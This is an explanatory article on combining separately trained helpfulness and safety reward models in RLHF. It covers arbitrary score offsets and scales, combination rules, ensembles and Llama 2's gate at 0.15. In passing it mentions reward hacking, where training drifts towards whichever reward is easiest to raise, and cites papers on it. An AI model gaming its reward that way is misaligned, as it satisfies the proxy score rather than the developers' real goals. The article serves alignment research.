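# Thresholds and weighted sums built from separately trained reward models

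## What does a reward score mean, and where does its arbitrary zero come from?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a sample of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores are then used in place of human judgement to train the language model. Many developers now use more than one reward model, commonly one for helpfulness and another for safety, and combine the scores into one training signal with a rule such as a weighted sum or a threshold on the safety score.

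Any such rule treats the two scores as comparable. Whether they are depends on how much of each score the training data determine, and they determine only part of it. A score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself, but the gap between 1.3 and 0.3 does when both scores are for responses to the same prompt.

### Learning from pairs

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. Comparisons are easier to give than grades. A rater may be confident about which of two responses is better without knowing whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

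To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had long used to rank players from the results of their matches. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

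Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, a gap of one gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

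*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions about annotators behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response is assumed to have a fixed underlying value, which each annotator perceives with some personal error. The annotator then picks whichever response seems better. If the difference between the annotator's errors on the two responses has a logistic distribution, the formula holds exactly.

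### The free zero

Only differences between scores enter the likelihood. Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

and so $\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$ for every pair in the data. The two reward models fit equally well, and a million further comparisons of the same kind would not separate them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly treat reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as members of one class.

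The added amount $c(x)$ is the offset. A constant offset shifts every score by the same amount, while a prompt-dependent offset can raise the scores for one prompt and lower them for another. Suppose a safety model gives two responses about cooking the scores 4 and 3, and two responses about drug doses the scores −1 and −3. Adding 5 to all four scores keeps the cooking responses ahead. Adding 5 to the drug-dose scores alone puts the better drug-dose response level with the better cooking response, at 4, and the model still fits the comparisons equally well. The original scores may well reflect a real difference in danger between the two topics, since a network generalises from one prompt to another, but the comparisons did not require the scores to reflect it.

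Reward scores have one free constant per prompt, rather than one in total, because annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), if a chain of comparisons connects all the items, and some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities, those scores are unique up to a single additive constant. Public leaderboards of language models connect their models this way. Sun and colleagues cite one in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. Reward-model data usually contain no chain linking responses to a cooking question with responses to a question about drug doses, so each prompt keeps its own constant.

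A leaderboard's ratings are defined only up to an added constant, which matters when comparing ratings across two leaderboards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits a separate set of Bradley-Terry ratings for each evaluator and fixes one reference rating at zero in each set. That choice doesn't affect differences within a set, but it means one can't simply subtract a rating in one set from a rating in another.

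Training still leaves the offset at some value, but that value is close to accidental. Where the last layer of the network adds a constant to its output, the constant cancels in every comparison, so the preference loss does not change it. The prompt-dependent part of the offset changes as a by-product of training. An update that separates the scores of two responses to one prompt also shifts scores for other prompts, because all prompts share the same weights, and the loss does not correct the shift. Bai and colleagues remark that their scores are "not directly meaningful", and when they compare several reward models in one analysis, they first add an offset to give all of them the same average.

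### What one unit measures

The comparisons do determine the size of score differences. The difference between two responses' scores is a log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities of being preferred, so it corresponds to a specific preference rate. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, which would worsen the fit if annotators in fact chose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues convert one unit of score into about 174 points of Elo, the rating scale that chess players use. On held-out comparisons, their reward model trained only on helpfulness data predicted the preference rates very well, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that its score differences were a little too small.

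This is a unit of agreement among annotators, though, and not a unit of value. Let $u(x,y)$ be the underlying value of a response and let $b$ measure the spread of the annotators' errors. The assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out then give

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)}{b}\right).$$

The reward model learns only the ratio of value to error, $u/b$ (plus an offset), so it cannot recover $u$ and $b$ separately. For the same pair of responses, careful annotators therefore produce a larger score gap than careless ones. Some statistical methods estimate a separate precision for each annotator, including one that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses for comparison, but their consensus scores still have an arbitrary scale.

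When the true quality gap between two options is known, we can measure how much annotators differ in their sensitivity to it. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap. One step of that gap raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. The factor may be smaller or larger for judgments of chatbot responses, but disagreement is common there too. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

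A nearly even split between two responses can mean that they are about equally good, or that one contains a serious safety flaw that most annotators missed. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a small gap in both cases. Suppose annotators prefer the more helpful of two responses 88% of the time and, in a separate task, the safer of two responses 73% of the time. The helpfulness gap is then two units and the safety gap one. The first difference doesn't necessarily matter twice as much, because the second may separate a sound answer from one whose danger takes expertise to see.

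A single dataset may not have one scale throughout, either. Xing constructs a case with three responses, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0, in which annotators find the difference between B and C much easier to see than the others. A majority picks the better response in all three pairings, but the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A. In real data the distortion seems modest. Across 15,001 votes on pairs of language models, Xing could reject the hypothesis that any single set of scores generated the results, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. So a single scale per reward model is probably a fair approximation, at least for data of that kind.

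The mix of training data also affects the scale. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the dataset from Bai and colleagues, some on the helpfulness part, some on the harmlessness part and some on both. Even when models trained on both parts ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-purpose models. This fits the under-confidence Bai and colleagues saw in much larger models.

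### Why developers train separate models

Helpfulness and safety conflict on some prompts, and a single overall judgement hides the conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Annotators who have to pick one overall winner each decide privately how to trade off the two, and they will decide differently. When Dai and colleagues asked about each quality separately, agreement among raters was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for a single combined judgement.

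Training one network on both kinds of data also has a drawback, as Tanwar and Atanasova's experiments illustrate. They tested their models on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

| Training data | Correct where the model should refuse | Correct where it should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% |
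| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The model trained on both performs worse than each specialist at that specialist's task, but it is the only one of the three that anyone could sensibly use alone. Training separate models therefore moves the trade-off from the annotation and the data mixture to the rule that combines the scores, where developers can see it and adjust it.

The practice is well established. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model built on a 70-billion-parameter network and a safety model built on an 8-billion-parameter one, each trained on its own comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, reports using 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness, but for safety it used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled individually as safe or unsafe. Such labels provide information about where zero lies, which comparisons do not, and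 Dai and colleagues also add them to the comparisons used to train their safety score.

Comparisons alone don't determine where a reward model's zero falls, so the zeros of two separately trained models need not be related. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) raises this problem for reward models trained on the same data. Each may settle on a different offset $c(x)$, which would make the minimum or median of their scores meaningless. A helpfulness model and a safety model have even less in common, since they learn from different comparisons, often over different prompts, and sometimes start from networks of different sizes. If both give a response a score of zero, we can't infer whether it is acceptably helpful or acceptably safe.

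### From scores to behaviour

Scores matter through what developers do with them, and there are two standard uses. The first is reinforcement learning. The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$, and it starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Pursuing reward alone would drive the policy towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the start:

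$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The positive number $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and require the probabilities to sum to one, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition. At the optimum, every response satisfies

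$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Apart from terms that are the same for all responses to the prompt, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ therefore equals $r/\beta$, and

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ over all possible responses, so in practice training only approximates this solution.

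For a single reward model, the arbitrary zero doesn't affect the optimal policy. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels, as Rafailov and colleagues note. The scale does affect the policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by two, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by about 7 to 1. Doubling all the scores raises the odds to about 55 to 1, the same effect as halving $\beta$.

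The second use, best-of-$n$ sampling, involves no further training of the policy. It draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. With one reward model, the choice depends only on the order of the scores, so neither the offset nor the scale can change it. The method also stays fairly close to the original policy. Eisenstein and colleagues give an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence from that policy, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples. But the order is less reliable than a reward model's accuracy might suggest. In their experiments on summarisation and helpful dialogue, reward models that differed in the random seed of their pretraining were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, yet two of them gave different responses the highest score more than half the time when scoring the same 16 responses.

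## Which ways of combining scores depend on the offsets and scales?

Suppose a language model writes two responses to the same prompt. Response A scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety, and response B scores 1.0 for both. Several simple rules would choose B. Its scores have a higher sum, 2.0 compared with 1.5, and its lower score is 1.0, compared with −0.5 for A. A gate that discards responses with safety scores below zero, then picks the most helpful one left, would also choose B because it discards A.

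Adding 3 to every safety score would fit the comparisons just as well. Separately, training on less consistent judgements might halve the scores.

| Rule | Original scores | Safety scores plus 3 | Safety scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B (2.0 against 1.5) | B (5.0 against 4.5) | A (1.75 against 1.5) |
| Minimum | B (1.0 against −0.5) | A (2.0 against 1.0) | B (0.5 against −0.25) |
| Product | B (1.0 against −1.0) | A (5.0 against 4.0) | B (0.5 against −0.5) |
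| Gate at safety 0 | B (A fails) | A (both pass) | B (A fails) |

In this example, adding the offset reverses the choice under every method except the sum, while changing the scale reverses it only under the sum. An offset never changes the sum's choice, but in other cases a change of scale can also reverse the minimum's.

### Offsets cancel in a weighted sum

Let the combined reward be $R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$, with a fixed weight $w_i$ for each reward model, and add an offset $c_i(x)$ to each model's scores. The combined reward becomes $R(x,y) + C(x)$, where $C(x) = \sum_i w_i c_i(x)$. Under the KL-penalised objective, a policy $\pi$ is then worth

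$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y) + C(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[C(x)\big].$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, because $C(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and the probabilities of those responses sum to one. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. The offsets can differ between prompts and between models.

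Rafailov and colleagues show that ranking several responses leaves the offset as arbitrary as comparing two does, so collecting longer rankings would not give the scores a meaningful zero either.

The closed-form solution shows what the policy does depend on. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\beta}\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big).$$

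Scores affect the relative probability of two responses only through the differences between them. If A and B start out equally likely, and both weights and $\beta$ equal 1, the optimal policy produces B 62% of the time when it produces one of the two. Adding 3 to the safety scores leaves this at 62%, but halving them makes A more likely, at 56%.

The offsets can be ignored only when a plain sum is used to choose among responses to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that "any non-linear transformation of the reward will be sensitive" to the offset, so the offsets matter again if extreme scores are clipped before being added. They also matter when responses to different prompts are compared. A developer who pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top-scoring tenth for further training will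 favour prompts with high offsets.

Scores can differ greatly between prompts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite an audit by Landesberg of 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Differences between prompts dominated a judge's overall correlation with the correct labels, so the correlation badly overstated the judge's ability to pick the best of the four responses. Some of those differences may be genuine, since some prompts are harder than others, but the audit shows that a good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that a score is useful for comparing responses to the same prompt.

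### A change of scale is a change of weight

Multiply every safety score by a positive number $a$. The combined reward is

$$w_h h + w_s (a s) = w_h h + (a w_s)\, s,$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the helpfulness and safety scores. A rescaled safety model with the old weight gives exactly the same reward as the old model with a new weight. Halving the safety scores in the example amounts to giving safety half the weight. A and B tie when $2.0 - 0.5w = 1.0 + w$, that is, when safety has two-thirds of the weight of helpfulness. Above that the sum favours B, and below it A.

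Matrenok, Menet and colleagues note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that the optimal policy depends on reward and penalty strength only through their ratio. With two reward models, the policy therefore depends on $w_h/\beta$ and $w_s/\beta$, and each model's scale multiplies one of these ratios. If the safety model has wider gaps between its scores, safety gets more priority over helpfulness and can also move the policy further from its starting point.

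Weights tuned for one reward model therefore don't carry over to its successor. Suppose a developer chooses equal weights and later replaces the safety model with one that ranks all responses in the same order but has gaps half as large between their scores. A now has the higher sum. Accuracy on held-out comparisons would not reveal the smaller gaps, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

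The developer could score the same responses with both models, compare the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, and adjust the weight by the ratio of those gaps. This works if the new scores are roughly a rescaled copy of the old ones. If the two models also disagree about which responses are safer, no single factor restores the old trade-off.

Researchers still treat the weighted sum's dependence on scale as an unsolved problem. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround for training on several rewards, and lists "scale sensitivity" among its faults. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a fixed weighted sum can also steer training towards whichever reward is easier to raise, even when each reward is meaningful on its own.

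*GDPO* (2026) reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. The closed-form solution doesn't predict this, since a larger weight always has more influence at the exact optimum. But real training can stop far from the optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward obtainable at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of that limit, while best-of-$n$ sampling came close. Scale and weight are still exactly equivalent, because the algorithm receives only the sum, but the effect of a given weight in a training run has to be measured.

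### Minimum, median and product

The main objection to summing scores is that a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another. Wang and colleagues give an example in which annotators compare each response with a reference response, separately for two qualities. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities. Another beats it 99% of the time on the first quality but only 45% on the second. In log-odds, the first response scores about 2.2 + 2.2 and the second about 4.6 − 0.2, so their sums are equal, at about 4.4. If the second quality is safety, most developers would want the first response. To address this, Wang and colleagues propose a log-sigmoid transformation of each score, which requires a reference response for every prompt.

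The minimum avoids this kind of compensation by judging each response on its worst score. But finding the worst score means comparing a level of safety with a level of helpfulness, and the result depends on the offsets. Adding a large enough constant to the safety scores makes helpfulness the lower score for every response, so the safety model has no influence. If a large enough constant is subtracted instead, only safety counts. Changing the scale can also change which response wins. If A scored 2.0 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety, and B scored 1.0 and 3.0, the minimum would favour A by 1.5 to 1.0. Halving the safety scores would reduce A's minimum to 0.75 and leave B's at 1.0, so B would win.

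The median of two scores is their average, so it behaves like a sum. With three or more models, the ranking by median depends on the offsets. If the example has a third model, for accuracy, which scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.8, the median is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. Adding 3 to the safety scores reverses the order, because the median for A rises to 2.0 while the median for B stays at 1.0.

Some developers use the average score minus the standard deviation, to penalise responses on which the models disagree. For two scores this is just the minimum in another form, since

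$$\frac{h+s}{2} - \frac{|h-s|}{2} = \min(h,s).$$

It therefore depends on offsets and scales in the same way.

Ranking by a product depends on the scores' offsets but not their scales, the reverse of ranking by a sum. Halving the safety scores halves every product and leaves the order unchanged, but adding 3 to them turns $hs$ into $hs + 3h$, which gives helpfulness extra influence. Negative scores are a worse problem, because a response with −2 for both qualities gets a product of 4 and ranks above one with 1 for both. Products make more sense for grades on a bounded scale that starts at zero.

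*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) considers the sum, minimum and product for combining rewards learned from different groups of people, and uses the product as its main example. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining. In Nash's bargaining problem, each party's gain is measured from what that party would get if negotiations failed, a natural zero that comparisons between responses don't provide.

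### Ensembles, and a penalty that sets the zero

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose, whose scores developers combine so that one model's mistake has less effect. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 warning about minimums and medians concerned ensembles, dealt with the differing offsets by adding a small penalty to the training loss. For a chosen response with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$, the loss becomes

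$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

(The original prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would drive scores away from zero. This is presumably a slip.)

If the two scores are $m + d/2$ and $m - d/2$, the penalty equals $4\eta m^2$. It is smallest when the midpoint $m$ is zero, and moving the midpoint to zero does not worsen the fit. Models trained on the same pairs then share the convention that zero lies halfway between the scores of the two responses that annotators compared. This convention gives the minimum and median of an ensemble a definite meaning.

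But a shared convention does not establish which responses are acceptable. The safety model in the earlier example gave two cooking responses 4 and 3, and two responses about drug doses −1 and −3. Centring each pair changes the cooking scores to 0.5 and −0.5 and the drug-dose scores to 1 and −1. The better drug-dose response now has the highest score of the four, even if both drug-dose responses are dangerous. A gate at zero would pass it and reject the lower-scoring cooking response.

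If a helpfulness model and a safety model are trained on different data, their zeros refer to different responses. The penalty acts only on the training pairs, so it guarantees nothing for new prompts or for the kinds of responses a policy produces late in training. It also doesn't put the models on a common scale.

Hugging Face's TRL training library now includes the penalty but leaves it off by default. The library's documentation page, *Reward Modeling*, recommends a coefficient of 0.01. It also describes a simpler method, subtracting a model's average score from all its scores, which removes a constant offset but not one that varies with the prompt.

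Even with the penalty, the minimum and median gave no clear advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five models with best-of-$n$ sampling and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. The results below are for ensembles of the largest models, each pretrained from a different random seed.

| Rule | Summarisation, best of 64 | Helpful dialogue, best of 32 |
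|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

With the smallest models, the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean on summarisation. No rule could correct mistakes that all the models shared. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses from the policy trained on the ensemble contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.

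Afrin and Shihab standardise each judge's scores using their mean and spread on separate data, and prove that prompt-dependent offsets remain after this step. These offsets cancel when responses are selected by their mean score across judges, but they increase the measured disagreement between judges. A rule that penalises disagreement therefore penalises both real uncertainty and arbitrary differences in the judges' zero points.

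Afrin and Shihab then compared six rules on 120 school-level mathematics problems, with five judges choosing among 32 attempts at each. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The test could not have detected small differences, because the model generating the attempts got only 3% of them right. Its advantage over the 2023 experiments is that mathematics problems have correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on another reward model's scores.

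Some theory also favours the mean. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if $n$ reward models are independent, bounded and correct on average, then the policy trained on their mean falls short of the ideal one by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Since offsets cancel in a mean, the models don't need correct zeros, and it is enough for their scores to be correct on average up to some function of the prompt.

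All of this evidence concerns models meant to measure the same quality. A helpfulness score and a safety score measure different qualities, so the success of the plain mean in ensembles is no reason to give the two scores equal weight. It also doesn't resolve the concern about compensation, which arises because the qualities differ.

### Gates and limits

A gate compares a score with a threshold. A constant offset changes the result of the comparison, but the developer can correct for it by moving the threshold. After adding 3 to the safety scores in the example, a gate at 3 selects B again. The developer could place the threshold by reading a sample of responses and finding the score at which they start to look unacceptable. A prompt-dependent offset is harder to correct, because no single threshold works for every prompt. If the offset is +3 for one topic and −3 for another, a gate at zero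 lets A through on the first topic and rejects both responses on the second.

Rescaling the scores does not affect a gate at zero, but any other threshold has to change by the same factor. For example, B's original safety score of 1.0 passes a gate at 0.75, but its halved score of 0.5 does not.

*GDPO* describes gated reward designs, in which the model receives an easier reward only if a harder one reaches a set threshold. Models trained this way did better on the priority objective than models trained only with a larger weight on that objective. The threshold has a clear meaning when the harder reward is something like the share of a program's tests that pass, but when it is a score learned from comparisons, the threshold's meaning depends on what a score of zero means.

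A limit on every response requires the policy never to produce a response with a safety score below some value $t$. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy that satisfies it is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{h(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } s(x,y) \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is sensitive to the same things as a gate. It can also become impossible to satisfy if the offset for some prompt puts every response below the limit.

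A limit on the average safety score can allow responses that a gate would reject. In the example, a policy that returns A with probability $p$ and B otherwise has an average safety score of $1.0 - 1.5p$. If the average must be at least zero, the most helpful allowed policy (ignoring the KL penalty) returns A two-thirds of the time, even though A would fail a gate. Adding 3 to the safety scores allows the policy to return A every time. Halving the original scores instead leaves the maximum at two-thirds.

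A prompt-dependent offset $c(x)$ shifts the average safety score over many prompts by $\mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$, whatever the policy. Offsets of +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half would therefore cancel, although they would make a gate unreliable. To set a limit on the average score, the developer needs to get only the average offset right, instead of the offset for each prompt. The average offset depends on the mix of prompts, so a limit chosen for one mix may be too strict or too loose for another.

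The following table shows whether each rule still ranks the responses to a prompt the same way when only one model's scores change.

| Rule | Constant offset | Prompt-dependent offset | Change of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Same | Same | Can change; equivalent to a new weight |
| Minimum | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Median of three or more | Can change | Can change | Can change |
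| Product of positive scores | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Gate | Can change, unless the threshold moves too | Can change | Same only for a threshold of zero |
| Limit on every response | Can change, unless the limit moves too | Can change | Same only for a limit of zero |
| Limit on the average over prompts | Can change, unless the limit moves too | Same if the offsets average to zero | Same only for a limit of zero |

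### Are there other rules that survive offsets?

Among rules that rate each response from its own scores, the weighted sum is essentially the only one whose ranking doesn't depend on the offsets. Suppose a rule rates higher scores as better, changes continuously with the scores, and keeps its ranking when we add any amount to either model's scores. Take a pair of scores $u$ that ties with $(0,0)$. Adding $u$ to both shows that $2u$ ties with $u$, and so with $(0,0)$. Half of $u$ must also tie with $(0,0)$. If $u/2$ ranked above $(0,0)$, then adding $u/2$ to both would rank $u$ above $u/2$, and so above $(0,0)$, contradicting the tie. The same argument rules out $u/2$ ranking below $(0,0)$. Repeating these steps and using continuity gives a whole straight line of score pairs that tie with $(0,0)$. Every other set of ties is a shifted copy of that line, and a rule whose ties form parallel straight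 lines ranks responses by a weighted sum.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has long dealt with the same problem. Adding up people's utilities requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, while helping the worst-off person requires comparing people's levels of utility. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who design systems that allocate scarce resources, therefore bases the choice of rule on both the principles the designer wants to respect and which comparisons between people are possible.

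Voting depends only on the order of each model's scores, so neither offsets nor scales can affect the result. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) build a set of reward models in which the share scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They aim to represent disagreement among people, and they train a separate policy on each reward model instead of combining the scores.

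Voting discards too much information to be a good way of combining helpfulness with safety. In the example, A gets the helpfulness model's vote and B gets the safety model's, and the same tie occurs on every pair where the two qualities conflict. Giving the safety model's vote more weight breaks the ties, but then the safer response always wins, however small the difference in safety and however large the loss of helpfulness. With three models, majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

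## How does Llama 2's safety gate work, and what fixes its threshold?

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot model released in 2023, against a helpfulness model and a safety model, with a gate that switches between their scores. The gate's threshold is a safety score of 0.15. Meta reports how well that value separated safe from unsafe responses in a labelled test set, so the threshold is specific to one trained safety model and would need checking again after each retraining.

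### The two reward models

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated the difference on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". For the safety data, they wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and recorded whether each response was safe. The preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of the safety pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out pairs where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

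Each reward model was trained partly on the other's data. For the helpfulness model, Meta mixed all its helpfulness comparisons in equal parts with samples from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model's data were 90% safety comparisons (Meta's own, plus the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues) and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons were most useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Sharing data doesn't make a score of zero mean the same thing in both models.

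The safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of Meta's held-out safety pairs. Agreement ranged from 94.3% when annotators had called one response significantly better to 55.3% when they could barely choose between the two.

Meta also changed the loss for the helpfulness model. It subtracts a margin $m$ from the score gap,

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big),$$

and the margin is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference. An offset still cancels, but a score gap is no longer a plain log-odds, so the margin alters the model's scale. In Meta's tests, a margin of up to 1 raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and a margin of up to 3 raised it to 62.9%. Both versions pushed scores towards two extremes, the larger margin more strongly. Touvron and colleagues took this as a reason to work on calibration in future, since reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes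 in the distribution of rewards.

### From two scores to one reward

Let $s$ and $h$ be the raw safety and helpfulness scores. Meta passes each through the sigmoid, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and combines them as follows:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma(s) & \text{if } x \text{ has a risk tag, or } \sigma(s) < 0.15,\\ \sigma(h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The risk tag marks prompts that Meta thought might draw out unsafe responses. The final reward is

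$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c(x,y))\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, undoes the sigmoid and returns the raw score of the model the gate selected. Without it, good responses would get nearly identical scores, because the sigmoid turns raw scores of 4 and 5 into 0.982 and 0.993. Whitening then rescales the scores using the batch's mean and spread. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

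Meta used this reward with the PPO algorithm in the last stage of training. The first four rounds of RLHF used only rejection sampling, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward.

On a tagged prompt, every response receives its safety score. These scores all come from one reward model, so its offset can't affect which response scores highest. The same holds on an untagged prompt if all the responses clear the gate, since they all receive helpfulness scores. The offsets matter on an untagged prompt when only some responses clear the gate. Those responses receive helpfulness scores and the rest receive safety scores, so which response scores highest depends on both models' offsets.

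### What passes at 0.15

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. The precision means that 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, and the other 11% were false alarms. The recall means that 55% of all unsafe responses scored below 0.15, and the other 45% passed the gate.

How many unsafe responses there are among those that pass depends on how common they were to begin with. In Meta's safety data as a whole, the pair labels imply that about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, then out of 1,000 responses:

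| | Below 0.15 | 0.15 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 242 | 198 | 440 |
| Safe | 30 | 530 | 560 |

About 27% of the responses that cleared the gate would be unsafe. The threshold therefore filters out the worst cases, but a pass does not show that a response is safe.

The risk tag makes up for much of this. A missed response to a tagged prompt still receives its low safety score, because the threshold doesn't affect tagged prompts. But this also means that Meta measured the threshold on the wrong kind of prompt. The test set consists of prompts written to provoke unsafe responses, most of which would presumably carry a tag.

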